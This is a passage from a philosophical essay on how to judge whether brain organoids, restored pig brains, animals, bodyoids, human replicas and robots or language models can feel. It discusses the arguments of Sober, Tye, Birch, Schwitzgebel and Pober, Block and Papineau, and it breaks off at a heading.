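Unlike an isolated hemisphere, a whole brain outside its skull would have a brainstem to wake it. In 2019 Zvonimir Vrselja and colleagues at Yale took 32 brains from pigs slaughtered four hours earlier and connected them to BrainEx, a system that pumped in oxygen and nutrients. Over six hours, circulation returned, many cells resumed working, and some synapses became active again. The team found no organised activity across the brain.

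But the fluid contained a drug that suppresses neural activity, and the researchers meant to prevent anything like awareness. Bayne and colleagues point out that without the drug, and at body temperature, organised activity might return, as it partly did in older experiments on isolated guinea pig brains. Someone would then have to decide whether the pig was conscious again. This case matters more for a replica than the isolated hemisphere does, because a living brain with its cortex and brainstem intact satisfies both those who think experience depends on the cortex and those who think it depends on the brainstem.

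Brain organoids are a long way from that. Researchers make them by growing stem cells in dishes the cells can't stick to, so the cells clump together and develop into a ball. Ishida, Kagan and colleagues (2026) say in *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research* that no organoid has yet matured beyond the equivalent of parts of an early prenatal brain. Oxygen doesn't reach the centre of a large organoid, and organoids have no nerves coming in from a body. Even so, some produce electrical waves a little like those of premature babies. Others respond to light, or have made muscle twitch after researchers attached the organoids to a mouse's spinal cord.

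Cultured neurons can also learn. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at the company Cortical Labs grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons in a flat layer on a chip and connected them to the video game Pong. Electrodes stimulated different parts of the layer depending on where the ball was, and the cells' firing moved the paddle. The electrodes delivered a regular pulse after each hit and several seconds of unpredictable stimulation after each miss. Within five minutes the cultures kept the ball in play for longer.

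The team called this sentience, by which they meant adapting to what is sensed, and other neuroscientists objected to the word. People learn many things without being aware of them, so learning alone is poor evidence of experience. The result is more interesting on Solms's theory, because he connects unpleasant feeling with rising uncertainty, and the cells behaved so as to receive less unpredictable stimulation. But he is writing about creatures that have to keep themselves alive, and technicians fed these cells whether or not they hit the ball.

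In 2025 Sergiu Pașca's laboratory at Stanford joined four organoids into a row that resembled the pathway that carries injury signals to the brain. One contained sensory neurons, and the others resembled parts of the spinal cord, thalamus and cortex. When the researchers added capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, activity passed along the row. They hope to use the joined organoids to find new painkillers.

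The assembled pathway can carry signals, but that isn't enough for it to feel pain. Some people with brain damage recognise a pinprick as painful and don't mind it, so the unpleasantness of pain seems to require more than a signal reaching the cortex. The pathway has no brainstem and only a tiny, immature piece of cortex, so neither researchers who think experience depends on the cortex nor those who think it depends on the brainstem would expect it to suffer.

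| Preparation | Cortex | Brainstem | Contact with the world | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated hemisphere | large but damaged | disconnected | none, or smell only | slow waves like those of deep sleep |
| Restored pig brain | whole | whole | none | single cells and junctions; a drug suppressed the rest |
| Typical cortical organoid | small and immature | none | none unless attached to something | simple waves |
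| Neurons playing Pong | flat layer of cells | none | electrodes | firing that changed with feedback |
| Pain pathway | small and immature | none | sensory neurons | passed along in response to capsaicin |

### What protection organoids should have

Current guidance recommends watching for possible experience in brain organoids. In 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research decided that organoids did not need special ethical review because there was no evidence that they could be conscious or feel pain, but it asked researchers to stay alert as organoids become more complex. Ishida and colleagues, who developed their recommendations at a 2024 meeting in Singapore, give similar advice. They think fears of imminent consciousness are exaggerated, and recommend measuring relevant traits as new methods appear and responding in proportion. They suggest paying particular attention to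 organoids that reproduce the brain's reward pathways, because suffering might require them. One of their lead authors, Kagan, works for a company that sells computers containing living neurons. This is a reason to check the group's reassurances against other sources, but most of the field agrees with them about present organoids.

A response in proportion needs something to be in proportion to. An obvious proposal is to measure how conscious an organoid is, perhaps with the perturbational complexity index, and to give it more protection the higher it scores. Kreitmair, in *Consciousness and the Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Research* (2023), argues that this is a mistake:

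1. A being either has experiences or has none, so consciousness doesn't come in degrees. A sighted person is conscious of more things than a blind person is, but isn't more conscious.
2. The moral status a being gets from consciousness must then depend on what its experiences are like. Someone who can have only two experiences, light and dark, has less of it than someone who can have a thousand.
3. A single number can't reveal what an experience is like, and no present theory lets researchers read this off the brain in enough detail. An organoid can't tell us, and we wouldn't know how to interpret its behaviour if it had any.
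4. So measuring an organoid's consciousness can't settle how much protection it deserves.

Kreitmair concludes that researchers need some other basis, and that it will probably involve judging how much risk of error we should accept.

Step 3 is convincing, because a brain in agony and a brain enjoying music might well get the same score. Step 2 is more doubtful. Kreitmair suggests that what matters is how many experiences a being can have and how complex they are, and she is unsure whether an unpleasant state matters more than a neutral one if the being has no sense of time passing. But most people would protect a creature that could feel only severe pain and relief before one that could see a thousand shades of grey and found none of them pleasant or unpleasant.

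If that is right, researchers can protect an organoid sensibly without knowing everything about its experience. They can check whether the tissue contains the structures that make things feel bad in humans. An organoid of the upper brainstem, or one that combined reward pathways with a mature cortex, would then call for more care than a larger organoid made of cortex alone. A complexity score could still help indicate whether an organoid was likely to have any experience at all.

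### What this means for parts of a replica

How likely a living "brainless" body is to feel anything depends greatly on which parts of the brain its makers leave out. If they prevented only the cortex from forming, it would be much like a child with hydranencephaly. Nobody could be confident that it felt nothing, and if Merker and Solms are right, it would feel a good deal. If they left out the brainstem as well, it would have none of the parts that either side thinks produce experience. It might still pull its hand away from a flame, because the spinal cord can produce that reflex on its own.

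Makers would have a practical reason to keep the brainstem, because it drives breathing and adjusts blood pressure and temperature. But the cells whose loss causes coma lie very close to cells that control breathing, so the bodyoid that is easiest to keep alive would also be the one most likely to suffer. Machines and drugs can take over much of the brainstem's work, as they do for brain-dead patients, so a body with no brain at all is possible in principle.

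A piece of cortex in a dish almost certainly feels nothing at present. Even an isolated human hemisphere, which is much larger and developed inside a child, seems to fall into something like permanent deep sleep. But these conclusions depend on the tissue being isolated. Bayne and colleagues suggest that artificial stimulation might wake an isolated cortex. When researchers grow human tissue inside mice engineered to lack a cortex, the mouse supplies a brainstem, blood, senses and a body. If rats without a cortex can feel, these mice probably could before receiving any human cells, and the added tissue might change what they feel.

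None of this casts doubt on cases A and B, which have all of these parts, connected in the usual way.

### Brains that are built differently

Other minds may not need everything that human minds need. Damage to the first visual area of the cortex blinds a person because human vision developed to depend on it. Birds have no layered cortex like ours, yet crows see well enough to make tools. As with the heart, something else may be able to do the job of a brain area that humans need.

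The instruments also depend on human evidence, since researchers checked the complexity index and the spectral exponent mainly against what adults and children said or did. Bayne and colleagues warn that an organoid might show familiar patterns without feeling anything, or feel something while showing patterns unlike ours. The problem is worse for the robot in case E, because it has no brain waves to measure and nobody has shown that a machine would need them to feel anything.

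People can easily draw opposite conclusions about insects from the same human evidence. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argued in 2016 that part of the insect brain does what the vertebrate midbrain does, so if Merker is right about humans, insects may well have experiences. The test in the 2021 defence of the cortex is whether an insect has circuits that could perform the computations it attributes to the human cortex, such as predicting the brain's own responses and broadcasting the result widely. This is fairer than requiring a cortex, but it still assumes that our way of producing experience is the only one.

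## What evolutionary relatedness shows about other minds

Without an agreed theory of consciousness, people mostly judge whether an animal is conscious by how it behaves and how closely it is related to us. They are sure that a burnt child feels pain, nearly as sure about a dog, and much less sure about a bee. Ancestry can be good evidence of pain even if it contributes nothing to the pain itself. The biochemical replica in case B has no ancestors, so people would have to judge it without this evidence or find a substitute.

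### One inherited cause or two separate ones

Each of us knows one mind from the inside and has to infer all the others. In *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, Sober (2000) thinks sample size is the wrong thing to worry about, although the traditional objection to this inference is that one case is too few. A thousand green balls drawn from one urn are no evidence about what is in an unrelated urn, but a single ball may be informative if the same person filled both urns from one sack. So we need a reason to think that our own mind and the other creature's are connected, and common descent can provide one.

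Biologists often prefer the family tree that requires the fewest evolutionary changes, and the primatologist Frans de Waal applied this idea to animal minds. Suppose humans and chimpanzees both nurse an injured arm. Humans do it because the arm hurts (mechanism M), but suppose an unfelt mechanism (A) could produce the same behavior. Suppose also that a much earlier ancestor had neither mechanism and didn't nurse its injuries.

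1. If chimpanzees have M, one change is enough. M arose once, before the human and chimpanzee lines split, and both species inherited it.
2. If chimpanzees have A, evolution needed at least two changes. M and A may have arisen separately after the split, or one may have arisen before it and turned into the other in one of the lines.

The hypothesis that chimpanzees feel pain is therefore simpler. Sober doesn't value simplicity for its own sake. He shows that under certain assumptions

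P(humans have M | chimpanzees have M) > P(humans have M | chimpanzees have A)

Our own pain is evidence that chimpanzees feel pain too if three assumptions hold: a trait is more likely in a descendant if the ancestor had it, no outcome is certain, and lineages evolve independently once they have split. But we can't work out from these assumptions alone how strong the evidence is, or whether chimpanzees are more likely than not to feel pain.

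### When the count comes out even

The argument fails if both hypotheses need the same number of changes.

| What we know about the two species | Changes needed if both have M | Changes needed if one has M and the other A |
|---|---|---|
| They inherited the behaviour, and an earlier ancestor had neither M nor A | 1 | 2 |
| The behaviour evolved separately in each | 2 | 2 |
| They produce it with different neural machinery | 2 | 2 |
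| The earlier ancestor already had A | 1 | 1 |

Some ants capture other ants and put them to work, and humans have kept slaves. The two behaviours are not homologous, meaning that humans and ants did not inherit them from a common ancestor. The similarity therefore does not justify inferring that the ants have a slave owner's motives.

If the two species use different neural machinery, evolution had to change the machinery twice, regardless of what the animals feel. Both kinds of machinery might produce pain, or only ours might, and we can't determine which by counting evolutionary changes.

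The argument also doesn't extend to abilities that the shared behaviour doesn't require. Sober considers whether chimpanzees, like humans, have beliefs about what others believe. Evidence that they have beliefs about food doesn't settle this. Unless they do something that requires the further ability, supposing that they lack it is just as simple as supposing that they have it. So if a chimpanzee nurses its arm, that may be evidence that the arm hurts but not that the chimpanzee dreads being crippled.

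Many animal psychologists have instead followed Morgan's canon, a rule that the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed over a century ago. It says not to explain behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it. Following the rule makes psychologists less likely to attribute feelings to animals that lack them, but more likely to miss real feelings. Sober pointed out that reducing one kind of error isn't enough to justify a rule. In 2000 he also thought that Morgan's own argument for the canon failed. He has since changed his mind, and Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) defend the argument in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*.

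### Why the argument weakens with distance

We can model the effect of evolutionary distance by giving each branch of a family tree a number between 0 and 1 for how well a trait at one end predicts the trait at the other. The correlation between two species is the product of the numbers along the path that joins them. To use illustrative numbers, two close relatives might have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while the correlation between either of them and a species that split off much earlier might be 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.45, or about 0.2. Suppose M and A are equally common overall. If one of the close relatives has M, the chance that the other has it is then about 90 per cent. For the distant species it is about 60 per cent, not much better than chance. Sober notes that this pattern depends on traits changing at similar rates in all the branches.

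The argument largely fails for octopuses and insects. In an interview with Carroll, Godfrey-Smith said the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived 500 to 600 million years ago, and it had no complex nervous system. In *Inferring Consciousness in Phylogenetically Distant Organisms* (2024), Godfrey-Smith concludes that complex behaviour, cognition and senses arose independently in vertebrates, in arthropods such as insects and crabs, and in cephalopods such as octopuses. If an octopus tends a wound in a complex way, it probably didn't inherit the behaviour from any ancestor it shares with us. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, a third in its brain, and a fly has around 200,000, but neither has a cortex or a thalamus.

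These animals may still share something more basic with us. Godfrey-Smith thinks evolution has conserved large-scale electrical rhythms across very different brains, including those of the flies whose attention researchers redirected. If these rhythms matter for experience and all these animals inherited them, an argument from descent could start from the rhythms instead of from wound-tending. But simple animals like jellyfish have such rhythms too, and Godfrey-Smith also requires senses and actions linked in a way that gives the animal a point of view.

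### Like effects, like causes

Tye has a rule that doesn't mention ancestors. If a cause has produced an effect every time we could check, we should expect the same cause behind the next instance of that effect, unless we have reason to think that some difference matters. Tye calls this Newton's rule, after a principle of Isaac Newton's, and told Oppenheimer (2026), in *How Can We Tell if a Machine is Conscious?*, that it is a way of not multiplying causes unnecessarily. Klein, in *Tense Bees and Shell-Shocked Crabs*, a review of Tye's book of that name, explains that the rule may not justify full belief that an animal feels pain, and only makes it rational to prefer that view to its denial.

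Tye looks for a whole pattern of behaviour, because pulling away from something harmful can be a simple reflex. An important part of that pattern is accepting pain to get or keep something valuable. In 2009 Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel reported that hermit crabs given small electric shocks inside their shells were more likely to leave a kind of shell they liked less. In *Interview with Michael Tye about invertebrate consciousness*, Tye grants that crabs have far fewer neurons than we do, but he sees no reason to think this changes the cause of their behaviour when it didn't change the behaviour itself.

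The rule depends heavily on the phrase "unless we have reason". Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, gives two examples of what the rule would imply without it. Researchers have taught a rat's spinal cord, disconnected from the brain, to avoid a harmful stimulus, and a nematode worm with 302 neurons can learn avoidance too. Humans often avoid things because they hurt, but few people would conclude from this alone that a severed spinal cord feels pain. Tye agrees that an animal's inner workings can give us reason not to draw the inference. He compares the leech to an automatic door, because the leech's receptors seem to trigger its movements directly, with no decision in between.

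But people disagree about which differences defeat the inference. Sceptics about fish and insects think lacking a cortex defeats it. Tye disagrees, partly because of the children born with almost no cortex. Klein adds that we can't always tell whether the behaviour is really similar. Morphine makes bees and crabs react less to harmful stimuli, perhaps because it relieves their pain, or perhaps because it sedates them. Insects also tear off a trapped limb. This looks like indifference to pain, but an insect's hard covering doesn't regrow, so the insect has little reason to protect a badly damaged leg.

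The rule therefore gives us a reason to take the crab's behaviour seriously, but we can't apply it to a disputed case without some idea of what consciousness does.

### Looking for abilities that come with awareness

Birch tries to supply that idea while assuming as little as possible. The best-supported theories of human consciousness rely on evidence from adults who can report their experiences, and we can't tell from them how much of the adult human mind an animal could lack and still be conscious. Theories that fit more animals, such as Merker's, rely on evidence from people who can't report their experiences. Birch therefore assumes only that perceiving something consciously, rather than unconsciously, makes it easier to use a cluster of abilities on it. He calls this the facilitation hypothesis, and it is compatible with many theories of consciousness.

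The proposed cluster includes three kinds of learning. In trace conditioning, an animal links two events separated by a gap, such as a tone and a later puff of air. In rapid reversal learning, it quickly adjusts when the rewarded and unrewarded options swap. In cross-modal learning, it connects information from different senses. According to Faunalytics' *How Should We Go About Looking For Invertebrate Consciousness?*, bees seem capable of all three.

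But a bee might do all this unconsciously, so Birch proposes testing bees with masking. If researchers flash a word and immediately follow it with a pattern, people may deny having seen the word even though it affects what they do next. With slightly different timing, they see it. If masking a stimulus removed all three abilities in bees at once but left simpler responses to it intact, bees would show the same kind of division that separates conscious from unconscious perception in humans. Nobody has yet done this systematically. The result would still be indirect evidence, but it would be much harder to explain without consciousness than a list of bees' abilities.

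Gottlieb (2024), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness*, objects that such markers may assume more than they appear to. He examines an influential set of markers centred on an animal's open-ended ability to learn about new combinations of stimuli and actions. In his view, this ability clearly counts as evidence of consciousness on only a few theories. For example, someone who thinks consciousness requires awareness of one's own mental states may not accept an animal's ability to learn as evidence that it is conscious.

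*Can a marker approach exclude?* also describes a dispute about animals that lack the markers. Some researchers think such an animal probably isn't conscious, while others think the lack of markers isn't evidence either way. The paralysed patients who later remembered vivid experiences show why missing behaviour can be poor evidence of missing experience. There is more reason to doubt that a worm is conscious if it can move freely but can't learn in any of these ways.

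Evidence of this kind has already influenced expert opinion. In 2024 the signatories of the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness recognised a realistic possibility that all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including octopuses, crabs and insects, are conscious. *Phenomenal interface theory* points out that the declaration relies heavily on behavioural markers, which leaves open how and why an insect would have experiences.

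### What independent evolution can show

When two animals inherit an ability from the same ancestor, studying the second adds little evidence about what the ability requires, because both may have kept whatever features the ancestor had. If two lineages developed the ability separately, any features they share are less likely to be accidents of one lineage's history.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Animal Consciousness* describes a 2020 experiment in which Andreas Nieder and colleagues trained crows to report with a head movement whether they had seen a faint shape. The crows didn't know which movement to make until the shape had gone, so the earlier brain activity couldn't have been preparation for the movement. When the shape was so faint that a crow sometimes saw it and sometimes missed it, activity in part of the forebrain matched what the crow later reported.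 Similar activity occurs in the primate cortex, but birds have no layered cortex, so the experiment suggests that different brain structures have evolved to do the same job. This is about as close as anyone has come to asking a crow what it experiences, but it doesn't show that the crow's report expresses an experience.

*How to Live in the Moment* explains that Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews hope to learn more from species in which consciousness evolved separately. If we knew that two species were conscious but their common ancestor was not, and consciousness served the same function in both, that would be tentative evidence that this function is part of what consciousness is. Each further species like this would strengthen the evidence. But we would first need to know which species are conscious, and this is disputed for octopuses and insects. Species can also evolve the same ability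 by different means, as bats and insects did with flight.

Evidence that other animals have feelings is stronger when separate lineages share many details that they had no need to share. Suppose octopuses and crows both had the cluster of abilities that comes with awareness in humans, and the whole cluster disappeared in both when a stimulus was masked, which stops humans from being aware of it. It would then be a strange coincidence if only humans felt anything. This reasoning doesn't require a recent common ancestor, but it does require that the behaviour evolved without anyone designing it to look like ours.

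### Behaviour designed to look conscious

Case E doesn't meet that condition. Its makers set out to produce human behaviour, and *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel and Pober, 2026) argues that this makes the behaviour weak evidence of a mind.

Their account of mimicry comes from biology. The monarch butterfly is toxic, and birds that have learned to recognise its wings leave it alone. In the standard account, the viceroy butterfly evolved similar wings because birds avoid whatever looks like a monarch. The monarch is the model, the viceroy is the mimic, and the bird is the receiver. The monarch's wings are a sign that it is toxic, and the way birds react to that sign would explain the viceroy's wings whether or not the viceroy was toxic too.

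People who say "hello" usually intend to greet someone, but a toy says it because its designers knew how children would take it. The sound is therefore no evidence that the toy intends anything. Schwitzgebel and Pober call something a consciousness mimic if the best explanation of its apparent signs of consciousness is that someone or something modelled them on another being's, for an audience that takes them as signs of consciousness. They think language models such as ChatGPT are largely mimics, because the first stage of training rewards a model only for matching human text.

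The argument then runs as follows:

1. When a mimic displays a sign, the sign is not normally enough to show that the mimic has what the sign indicates in the model.
2. Many AI systems, including many possible robots, are consciousness mimics.
3. So for these systems, we can't infer consciousness from the signs that would indicate it in a human.

A robot that copies the outward signs of pain might happen to be in pain, just as a viceroy butterfly might happen to be toxic. But anyone who claims that the robot is in pain needs a separate argument.

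One objection is that mimicking a feature well may require having it. A machine that had to act for years as if it remembered its friends would probably need a working memory of them. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept this. If receivers kept getting better at telling mimics from models, a mimic might eventually have to acquire the feature itself to pass. But most receivers are easily satisfied. People enjoy toys that fool nobody, and language models have fooled many people without pressure from ever more discerning receivers. The objection is also stronger for memory than for feeling, because we know much better what a task requires a machine to remember than what it requires a machine to feel.

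Another objection is that children copy too. A child who hears someone call an unfamiliar object a "blicket" may say "blicket", yet nobody doubts that the child has a mind. Schwitzgebel and Pober answer that the child says the word because she has understood what it refers to, and that she doesn't cry in order to resemble a person crying. Whether something is a mimic depends on why it behaves as it does, not just on whether it copies.

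That answer makes the sceptic's argument depend on how a particular machine came to behave as it does, which can change. Developers also reward language models for correct answers and for reaching goals, and Schwitzgebel and Pober say this makes the models less than pure mimics. If developers trained machines mainly through success in the real world, the argument would no longer apply to them.

Schwitzgebel and Pober's Copernican argument implies that we should presume that an alien who steps out of a spaceship and greets us is conscious, but needn't presume this of a robot that rolls out of a factory and does the same. They agree that if the two were identical in everything that matters for consciousness, either both would be conscious or neither would. The robot's history only affects what we may conclude while we don't know what matters for consciousness. They take no position on whether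 Swampman has a mind.

Their argument fits with Tye's rule, because if something was designed to appear a certain way, that is one reason to suspect that its behaviour has a different cause. Tye thinks machines can be conscious, but he too would look inside a robot that behaved as if it were in pain to see whether anything like beliefs and decisions led to the behaviour.

### Why a replica's cry is better evidence than a robot's

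Suppose the robot in case E burns its hand and cries out. By Bayes's rule,

odds that it feels pain after the cry = odds before the cry × P(cry | pain) / P(cry | no pain)

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose an observer begins with a 10 per cent probability that the robot can feel a burn. A robot that felt the burn would cry out with probability 0.95. But its makers tested it until it reliably cried out, so it would do so with probability 0.9 even if it felt nothing. Hearing the cry therefore multiplies the observer's odds of 1 to 9 by 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06, which raises the probability of pain only from 10 per cent to about 10.5 per cent. An observer who began at 60 per cent would end at about 61 per cent.

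Now suppose that an animal nobody had designed behaved in the same way, and that the probability of this behaviour would be 0.2 if the animal felt nothing. The likelihood ratio would be 4.75, and the same observer's probability that the animal feels would rise from 10 per cent to about 35 per cent.

Case B needs a different calculation, because its makers planned its nerves as well as its cries. Finding human nerves in a body made to have them is no surprise, whether or not the body feels anything. What matters is whether working human nerves and a working human brain are enough for pain. Suppose there is a 90 per cent probability that experience depends only on what a body is doing now. The replica, which works as we do, would then feel the burn with a probability of, say, 0.98. In the remaining 10 per cent history matters, and we can suppose an even chance that a copied human genome supplies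 enough of it. The total is

0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.932

or about 93 per cent. Someone who thought it equally likely that history matters would still get 74 per cent. The replica's cry is good evidence that this particular burn hurts, because it comes about in the way that a human cry does.

A company might sell replicas like the one in case B because customers like things that act human. The smile's effect on an audience would then be part of its explanation, so someone could object that the replica is a mimic too. But the company would have produced the smile by reproducing what produces smiles in people, as if a butterfly could get the monarch's wings only by making the monarch's poison. Schwitzgebel and Pober allow that sufficiently similar inner workings might make it plausible again to treat two beings alike. The same might apply to the robot in case E if its computer simulated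 a human brain in detail and that simulation produced its cries. Whether the simulation felt anything would then depend on whether functionalists or biological naturalists are right.

### How a replica can inherit without ancestors

Sober's argument depends on a common cause that links one being's inner states to another's. Shared ancestry is the most familiar kind, but there are others. Students of the same teacher resemble one another, and so do people who caught influenza in the same outbreak. If creatures from another planet had no such link to us, Sober thinks that knowing our own minds would give no extra support for attributing mental states to them, and we would have to judge from their behaviour alone.

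A replica grown from a copied human genome (case B) has no human ancestor, but in one sense it inherits the results of human evolution. Natural selection shaped human pain over a very long time, as animals whose bodies warned them of damage left more young. The results are in the genome, so makers who copy it copy them too, even if they don't understand how pain works. If selection had given humans the unfelt mechanism A instead, the replica would have A as well. The same kind of dependence makes a parent's traits evidence about a child's.

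A robot that learns from recordings of people also resembles us through a common cause, but copying recordings passes on much less than inheritance does. If a mechanism without feeling had made humans produce exactly the same sounds and gestures, the recordings would have been identical, and so would the robot. We can therefore learn a lot from the robot's behaviour about how humans act, but almost nothing about whether it shares the cause of those actions.

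The being in case D falls between them. If its makers modelled its organisation on ours, it inherits that organisation but not the chemistry. Sober's count is then tied, as it is for any two creatures with different machinery, so we would need to know whether the chemistry matters.

Case C, by contrast, has human ancestors but may lack the mechanism. A bodyoid's cells descend from human cells as directly as anyone's do, but if its makers left out the entire brain, that absence is far better evidence about what it feels than its ancestry is.

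## Whether there is a fact about where the line falls

Functionalists and biological naturalists disagree about whether a being with foreign chemistry could feel a burn, but both usually assume that it either could or couldn't. Ned Block has argued that nobody has any idea how to find out which. David Papineau thinks the question may have no factual answer. Others think people partly draw the line themselves when they decide what to care about.

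### An android on trial

Block (2002), in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, uses the example of Commander Data, an android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. In one episode a court has to decide whether someone may switch Data off and take him apart without knowing how to reassemble him. Block supposes that Data's inner states affect one another and his behaviour in all the ways that common sense recognises in people, so pain makes him moan, for example. But Data need not share any features of human minds that only scientists have discovered, and his brain is physically very different from ours.

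Data's likeness to us is a reason to think he has experiences. Learning that his head contains different material weakens that reason, but Block doesn't think the difference is enough to justify believing that Data feels nothing. Block also can't think of any evidence that would justify a belief either way. The science of consciousness starts from humans and animals with similar brains, in which a certain organisation and a certain physical make-up always occur together. To learn which of the two matters, researchers would need a subject who has only one of them, and they would need to know already whether that subject has experiences. Data has the organisation without the make-up, but researchers don't know whether he has experiences.

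Researchers might instead look for laws of consciousness and check whether Data obeys them. In humans, the intensity of a sensation follows a power law:

perceived intensity = k × (stimulus intensity)ⁿ

The exponent n differs from sense to sense. If it were 0.5 for brightness, a light would have to be four times as strong to look twice as bright. The law also covers how full someone's mouth feels as an experimenter adds wads of paper. If Data's reports didn't fit the law, he might lack experience, or the law might describe only human nerves. Researchers couldn't tell which without already knowing whether he was conscious.

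If Data is conscious, someone who thinks experience is physical could say that it is either our kind of brain process or Data's kind. Block doubts that anyone could have good evidence for such an either-or theory. Water freezes by forming a lattice, while molten glass hardens without one, and scientists treat these as two processes instead of calling both "freezing". So people who believe that experience is real and physical should expect it to have a single underlying nature, which Data would lack. Yet they have no good reason to deny that he is conscious. This conflict is the main part of what Block calls the harder problem.

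### McLaughlin's reply

The philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied that Block misunderstands why we believe in other minds. In his view, when people behave as we do, their behaviour is evidence that they are physically like us inside, and that likeness justifies the belief. We are sure that babies have experiences, though they can do little that adults can, but we wouldn't be sure of a robot that did only what a baby does. We also think a paralysed person with advanced Alzheimer's disease can feel. If Data turns out to be physically unlike us in the relevant ways, we should conclude that he isn't conscious.

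Block gives three answers. First, Data may share our physical basis after all, if that basis is the organisation itself or an either-or property, and McLaughlin hasn't ruled this out. Second, we infer like causes from like effects, and experience might cause both Data's behaviour and ours, whatever produces that experience. Third, behaviour can reveal inner structure. Nineteenth-century scientists worked out the basic design of human colour vision from observations such as the colours of afterimages, long before anyone could examine the cells involved.

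McLaughlin explains well why we trust that babies feel, and his account would also justify confidence about the biochemical replica in case B. But if Data's behaviour stops being evidence that he feels, that only removes a reason to believe he does. To deny it, we would need independent support for the claim that experience depends on our physical make-up.

### From not knowing to nothing to know

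Papineau's *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?* starts from a similar difficulty. To find out what pain is physically, researchers look for a property that people have whenever they report pain and lack whenever they deny it. This test excludes activity that occurs only in stabbing pains, which is too narrow, and activity that pain shares with painless sensations of heat, which is too broad. But if some physical property P passes the test, so will S, the pattern of causes and effects that P carries out, because nobody can have P without S. A silicon duplicate of a person could have S without P, and it would say it was in pain whether or not it was.

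The doubt could even arise between people. Papineau imagines scientists discovering that pain in men and pain in women depend on different arrangements of neurons that perform the same computation. Women could still trust what other women said about their pain, but they couldn't rule out that men were talking about something else.

Block thinks there is a fact about whether the silicon duplicate is in pain, even if we can't discover it. Papineau thinks there is no such fact, because our concept of pain is too vague. He thinks people form the concept by attending to an experience and thinking "that feeling", much as quotation marks pick out the words between them. Every feeling anyone has picked out this way came with both P and S, and nothing in how people use the concept determines which of the two it refers to. According to *No way into Moggy's mind*, a Times Higher Education review of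 the book in which Papineau first developed this view, not even "an omniscient God" could decide whether a cat or a silicon duplicate is conscious.

José Luis Bermúdez objected that Papineau contradicts himself by saying both that pain is a material property and that no material property is definitely the one we call pain. Mole answers with the example of a brewery in *Supervaluation for Papineau's Phenomenal Concepts*. Suppose a multinational buys Jones's Brewery and moves production elsewhere. There may be no answer to whether the new beer is still Jones's beer, because nobody settled whether the name required the old methods. But anyone who pointed to a pint before the takeover and said "This is Jones's beer" was right, because the sentence is true however we make the name precise. "Pain is a material property" can be true in the same way, because both candidates for what "pain" names,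 P and S, are material.

Mole's answer also keeps ordinary claims about pain true. A woman with a burnt hand has both P and S, so the claim that she is in pain is true whichever we choose.

Balog raises a more serious problem in *Hard, Harder, Hardest*. Papineau says that the silicon duplicate "definitely feels as it does" and that only our word for the feeling is vague. Balog replies that if pain is a definite state, and P and S are different states, then at most one of them is pain, and our word refers to that one. In Balog's account, a thought about a present pain contains the pain itself, so the thought refers to whichever of P and S the pain is, although nobody could tell which by studying the brain from outside.

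Balog's account lets us keep the conviction that there is a fact, but it assumes that exactly one of the two properties is pain, which Papineau doubts. Even if Balog is right, the makers of a silicon duplicate couldn't find out whether they were hurting it.

### When the facts that matter morally are indeterminate

Vague concepts rarely cause much trouble. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, yet most men are clearly bald or clearly not. Birch (2022), in *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals*, expects consciousness to be vague in this mild way. The layered cortex of mammals evolved gradually, so some ancestral animals presumably had a structure that was neither clearly layered nor clearly not. Few living species, if any, are borderline cases of that kind. Papineau's indeterminacy is far more extensive, because it covers every being that shares our organisation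 but not our neurons.

Birch's argument applies to a common form of materialism, on which experience is physical but nobody could work this out just by analysing the concept of experience. He uses N for the mechanism in the human brain that goes with experience, and F for the more general function that N performs, which might be making information available throughout the brain. The argument is as follows:

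1. If a being's interests register in conscious experience, they deserve higher priority than the interests of a being that behaves similarly but isn't conscious.
2. For many birds, fish, crabs, insects and octopuses, whether their interests register in this way depends on whether the states that represent things to them as good or bad are conscious.
3. It is indeterminate whether "conscious" refers to N, which these animals lack, or to F, which many of them have.
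4. So for many of these animals, it is indeterminate whether their interests deserve the higher priority.

A critic could deny the first premise by arguing that it is bad for a creature to be in a state it is trying to escape, even if it feels nothing. Birch thinks that trying to escape isn't enough. In one experiment, people worked harder for larger sums of money even when the picture of the money appeared too briefly to see consciously, so value can influence behaviour without being felt. Simple learning programs also represent value, and few people think the programs' interests count.

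The second premise is harder to deny for octopuses than for insects. The biologist Robyn Crook injected octopuses with acetic acid, and they groomed the spot until she numbed it. They later avoided the chamber where she had injected them and preferred one where she had numbed the spot. The injection was evidently bad for them, but whether they felt it remains an open question.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Nicholas Shea suggested that a concept refers to whatever explains the successful predictions people make with it. Suppose a woman calls certain places "that sort of neighbourhood" and correctly predicts that someone will soon pick up the litter there. These neighbourhoods have little poverty and few guns. Her prediction succeeds because of the low poverty rather than the scarcity of guns, so her phrase refers to places with little poverty. Perhaps successful predictions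 about experience could determine in the same way whether our concept of it refers to F or N. One such prediction is that people will usually remember what they saw consciously and forget what they saw unconsciously.

Birch replies that F and N both explain this, F in terms of what the brain does and N in terms of the neurons that do it. To decide between them, we would need successful predictions about the experience of beings with F but not N, such as robots. But counting those predictions as successful would already assume that F is what matters.

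A critic could also question whether N is limited to mammals. If the mechanism that matters were something like the large-scale electrical rhythms that Godfrey-Smith finds in both humans and flies, many animals would have both N and F, and there would be a fact about them after all. This would not help the robot's case, because the robot would still lack the mechanism.

Someone could also reject this form of materialism. Dualists can say the concept refers to something non-physical, so they don't have to choose between N and F. Birch warns that an unwelcome moral consequence gives us reason to hope a theory is false but isn't evidence against it.

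### Drawing the line by what we care about

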